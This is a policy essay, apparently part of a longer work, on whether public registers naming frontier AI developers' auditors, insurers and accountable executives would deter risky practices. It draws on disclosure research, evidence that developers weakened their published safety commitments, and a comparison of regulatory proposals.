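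Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of disclosure is fair when applied to the terms people accept before installing an app. A register of AI developers would have fewer and better-paid readers, such as officials, insurers, reporters and the lawyers who approve a hospital group's software contracts. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

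One popular example of successful disclosure is doubtful, though. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, and *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cited their study as evidence that some ratings are highly effective. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the case with better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, and that nearby counties without the new grades showed the same improvement.

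Fung and colleagues found that information works when it reaches people as they make a decision they would be making anyway, as restaurant grades do when diners see them at the door. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the Bush administration introduced in 2002 left millions of Americans unsure what to do, and many came to ignore them. A list of AI executives on a government website could also be ignored unless customers or cloud providers checked it before signing a contract.

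Frontier AI puts many people at risk who buy nothing from the developer. Customers may care about price and speed, and a regulator may be the only powerful reader of the register who cares about these people. But a regulator could get the names from a confidential filing, so the best reason to publish them is that outsiders could then see when the regulator was doing nothing about an obvious problem, such as a developer on its third auditor in two years.

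The closest comparison is the American database of drug companies' payments to doctors. Few patients consulted it, but reporters used it to expose a leading cancer specialist.

### Does the response cost more than the risk gains?

Suppose that skipping a precaution would let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million. If there is a 5% chance that outsiders will find out and react, their reaction must cost the developer more than $10 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.05) for the shortcut to lose money on average. The largest fine under California's law is $1 million, one ten-thousandth of that amount.

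A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $1.75 trillion would erase $17.5 billion in market value, which could be enough to discourage risk-taking. But the price could rise if investors care more about an early release than a skipped test.

If the early release would add $2 million to an executive's bonus, the same 5% chance will deter them only if they could lose more than $40 million. A lifetime ban from senior jobs could cost a top executive that much. This is the best argument for naming people as well as companies, because a penalty that would end someone's career may barely affect a very large company.

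Competition weakens the effect of naming. A month's lead is worth more when rivals are close behind, and if every developer takes the same shortcuts, a customer who objects has nowhere better to go. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge risk relative to their competitors, so the others can use one company's lapse as an excuse.

Reputation also seems to pressure the worst companies more than the others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose about their models, found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. It suggests that these companies all have a reason to avoid scoring badly but no reason to stand out. On a register, a developer with no auditor would look very bad, but one that hired the strictest auditor might gain little.

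The financial benefits of openness may sometimes cover its cost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good safety records make a careful developer easier to defend in court. They cite research on nuclear operators, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which suggests that such records can also make it easier to get insurance and finance. AI insurers have much less experience, so they may not yet offer a discount for good records. A developer that can't pay for the damage it might cause also has less to gain from a lower risk of lawsuits.

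The best evidence for this premise comes from a study of nineteenth-century New England bankers, in which those with more of their own wealth at stake took fewer risks.

### Does the company change course before harm occurs?

When a US law required factories to disclose their toxic pollution, some chemical companies cut it before the public and the press responded, according to Weil and colleagues. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems after a law required suppliers to report contamination to customers. They found that the larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to every household, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

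*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found the opposite reaction in a laboratory experiment. People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. As a result, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less than they did without disclosure.

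Disclosure probably backfired for two reasons. Advisers inflated their advice when they expected listeners to discount it, and some felt that a warning made it fair to mislead, an effect called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that disclosure could also backfire with estimates of house prices.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports an important exception. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and told other people, who could see only a corner of it, how many were filled in. The table compares the results when advisers had a choice about their pay and when they did not.

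| | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers had to accept a conflict: average exaggeration | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Advisers could refuse a conflict: share who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Advisers could refuse a conflict: share of people who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure led advisers to give worse advice when they couldn't avoid a conflict of interest, but it persuaded many to refuse a conflict they could avoid. A safety auditor in Illinois has to take the developer's money, so recording the payer in the register might only ease the auditor's conscience. Auditors can refuse consulting contracts, shares and job offers from the developer, and listing those in the register would give them a reason to do so. The fee needs a different remedy, such as having a regulator choose and pay the auditor.

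The effect of disclosure may also depend on who makes it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which 52% of people followed bad advice from an adviser with a hidden conflict of interest, and 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about rejecting it. The pressure to comply was much weaker when they learned of the conflict from someone else. This is an argument for an official register over a notice on the auditor's or developer's own website.

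These experiments involved strangers and a few dollars, with no legal or career consequences. Disclosure has worked better in some experiments with penalties or repeated feedback, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also report perverse effects of disclosure among advisers with reputations to protect. A lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch than a lying adviser, since years could pass before anyone learned that a safeguard was too weak.

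Rare disasters are a poor deterrent. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, an executive who stays four years has a 99.96% chance of leaving before one happens. Executives will take more precautions if smaller failures, such as an unsealed test or a late incident report, also have consequences for them.

American companies became more cautious after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives certify company accounts, but other rules changed at the same time, so certification may not have been the cause.

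### Does the danger fall or only move?

If the named executive in the example orders the team to close the test computers' network connection, the danger to outsiders falls, whatever the executive's motive.

Other responses improve appearances without reducing risk. Weil and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals required to publish some patient safety measures discouraged admissions of high-risk patients. An auditor with a public record could similarly turn down the developer that most needs a strict audit. Shen and colleagues note that more foods listed sesame as an ingredient after American law made it a declared allergen, since over-reporting is less likely to bring a penalty than under-reporting. A developer could likewise list forty accountable executives, making it hard to tell which one can stop a test.

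A developer could also move dangerous work to a contractor, to a model just below the legal threshold, or to a system that only its own staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, an April 2026 paper, proposes disclosures about in-house models, using high-level public summaries, redacted reports and secure audits to protect secrets. The paper acknowledges that greater openness could intensify the race between developers. Its prediction that better oversight would outweigh this is reasonable but untested.

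A careful developer can lose business to a careless one, which can cancel out the safety gain. Suppose two developers do equal amounts of frontier work, and one has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year while the other has a 30 in 10,000 chance. The safer company halves its risk per unit of work, but this delays it, and a fifth of its business goes to its rival. Its own risk falls to 4 in 10,000 and its rival's rises to 36, so the total stays at 40.

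The example assumes that only one of the companies takes more care. A register that covers both would put some pressure on each, which is a good reason to include every large developer and every dangerous in-house test. A register can't do much about a foreign developer with no business in the country.

American trucking offers a warning here, since some companies with bad safety records closed and registered again under new names.

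### What studies of AI developers have found

Nobody has measured whether naming an auditor, insurer or executive changes what an AI developer does. The recent studies cover what companies publish, which is easier to observe than how they run their tests.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on commitments they made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, with a range from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company with strong but undisclosed security would have scored badly. They criticize the White House for not creating a way to monitor the promises. The 2026 accord could repeat that mistake if its six signatories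 keep their auditors' names and findings private.

Public scoring has not produced steady improvement either. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition covered different companies and revised the questions, which probably explains part of the fall.

Zhu's study comes closest to testing a law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to justify important changes to their frameworks. When describing their revisions, developers failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or deleted them, and developers were less likely to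 identify these changes than those that strengthened commitments.

The law may encourage weaker promises, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and deleting a promise avoids that risk. The figures don't show this effect so far. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before the law and 72% after it.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, discussed the EU AI Act's documentation duties and adapted their pages in response. Better documentation may help the next user of a model, but it isn't evidence that the developer took fewer risks while building it.

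### Rival views on what to do instead

The main proposals for regulating frontier AI differ partly because their supporters doubt different premises.

| View | Which premise it doubts | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency first | None of them | Developers keep weakening their published promises and nobody reacts |
| Voluntary certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits | That a government reader can judge what it reads | Developers flock to the most lenient certifier, or certified developers have as many incidents as others |
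| Binding minimum standards | That outsiders' reactions cost a developer enough | Developers tighten their own frameworks without such standards, or have as many incidents with them |
| Approval before release | That developers change course in time | Most serious harm begins before a model reaches the approval stage |
| Added paperwork favours incumbents | That the change lowers the danger | Small developers enter and grow as fast after the duties begin |

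Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is an example of the first view. A developer would publish its framework, identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" and certify on its website that it had complied. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the developer would have 30 days to fix them. A company that skipped a safety test in June might therefore avoid a penalty by running it after officials complained in August, even though customers had been using the model all summer.

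The case for starting with transparency is that experts still disagree about the risks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main task of regulation for now. Zhu's results are early evidence against relying on transparency alone, because developers kept weakening their promises even though the promises were public.

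Anthropic has since gone further than its 2025 proposal, with a draft bill that would require outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the section that overrides state laws.

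*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, because Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This replaces a small penalty with a potentially large reward, since avoiding a $10 billion claim matters far more to a developer than avoiding a $1 million fine.

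Developers would also have reason to look for a lenient certifier, much as Bullock expects Illinois's paid auditors to compete on leniency. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a victim of misuse would still lose a chance to sue, even if the certifier had been careless.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to decide what is safe enough. Under its 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, officials would set minimum standards and government examiners would check whether developers met them. In an emergency, officials could halt dangerous work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Each developer would also name an officer responsible for its framework. Anthropic's 2025 proposal has the same requirement, so a register of responsible officers might win support from people who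 disagree on most other points.

Minimum standards could build on what companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But Weil and colleagues warn that disclosure works badly where there are no agreed measures of risk, and the lack of such measures would also make it hard to write good standards.

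Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer could not earn money from a dangerous model until officials had reviewed it. The government can already act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock criticises the government for improvising without due process, and an approval law would at least set out the grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. But approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model in-house.

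The argument that regulation favors incumbents rests on fixed costs. If outside audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Ball adds that computing thresholds will eventually cover smaller firms as the frontier advances. Anthropic's proposal exempts start-ups, and ARI's covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training. Filing the names of an executive, an auditor and an insurer would cost almost nothing, so the objection applies mainly to laws that require small developers to hire an auditor or buy insurance.
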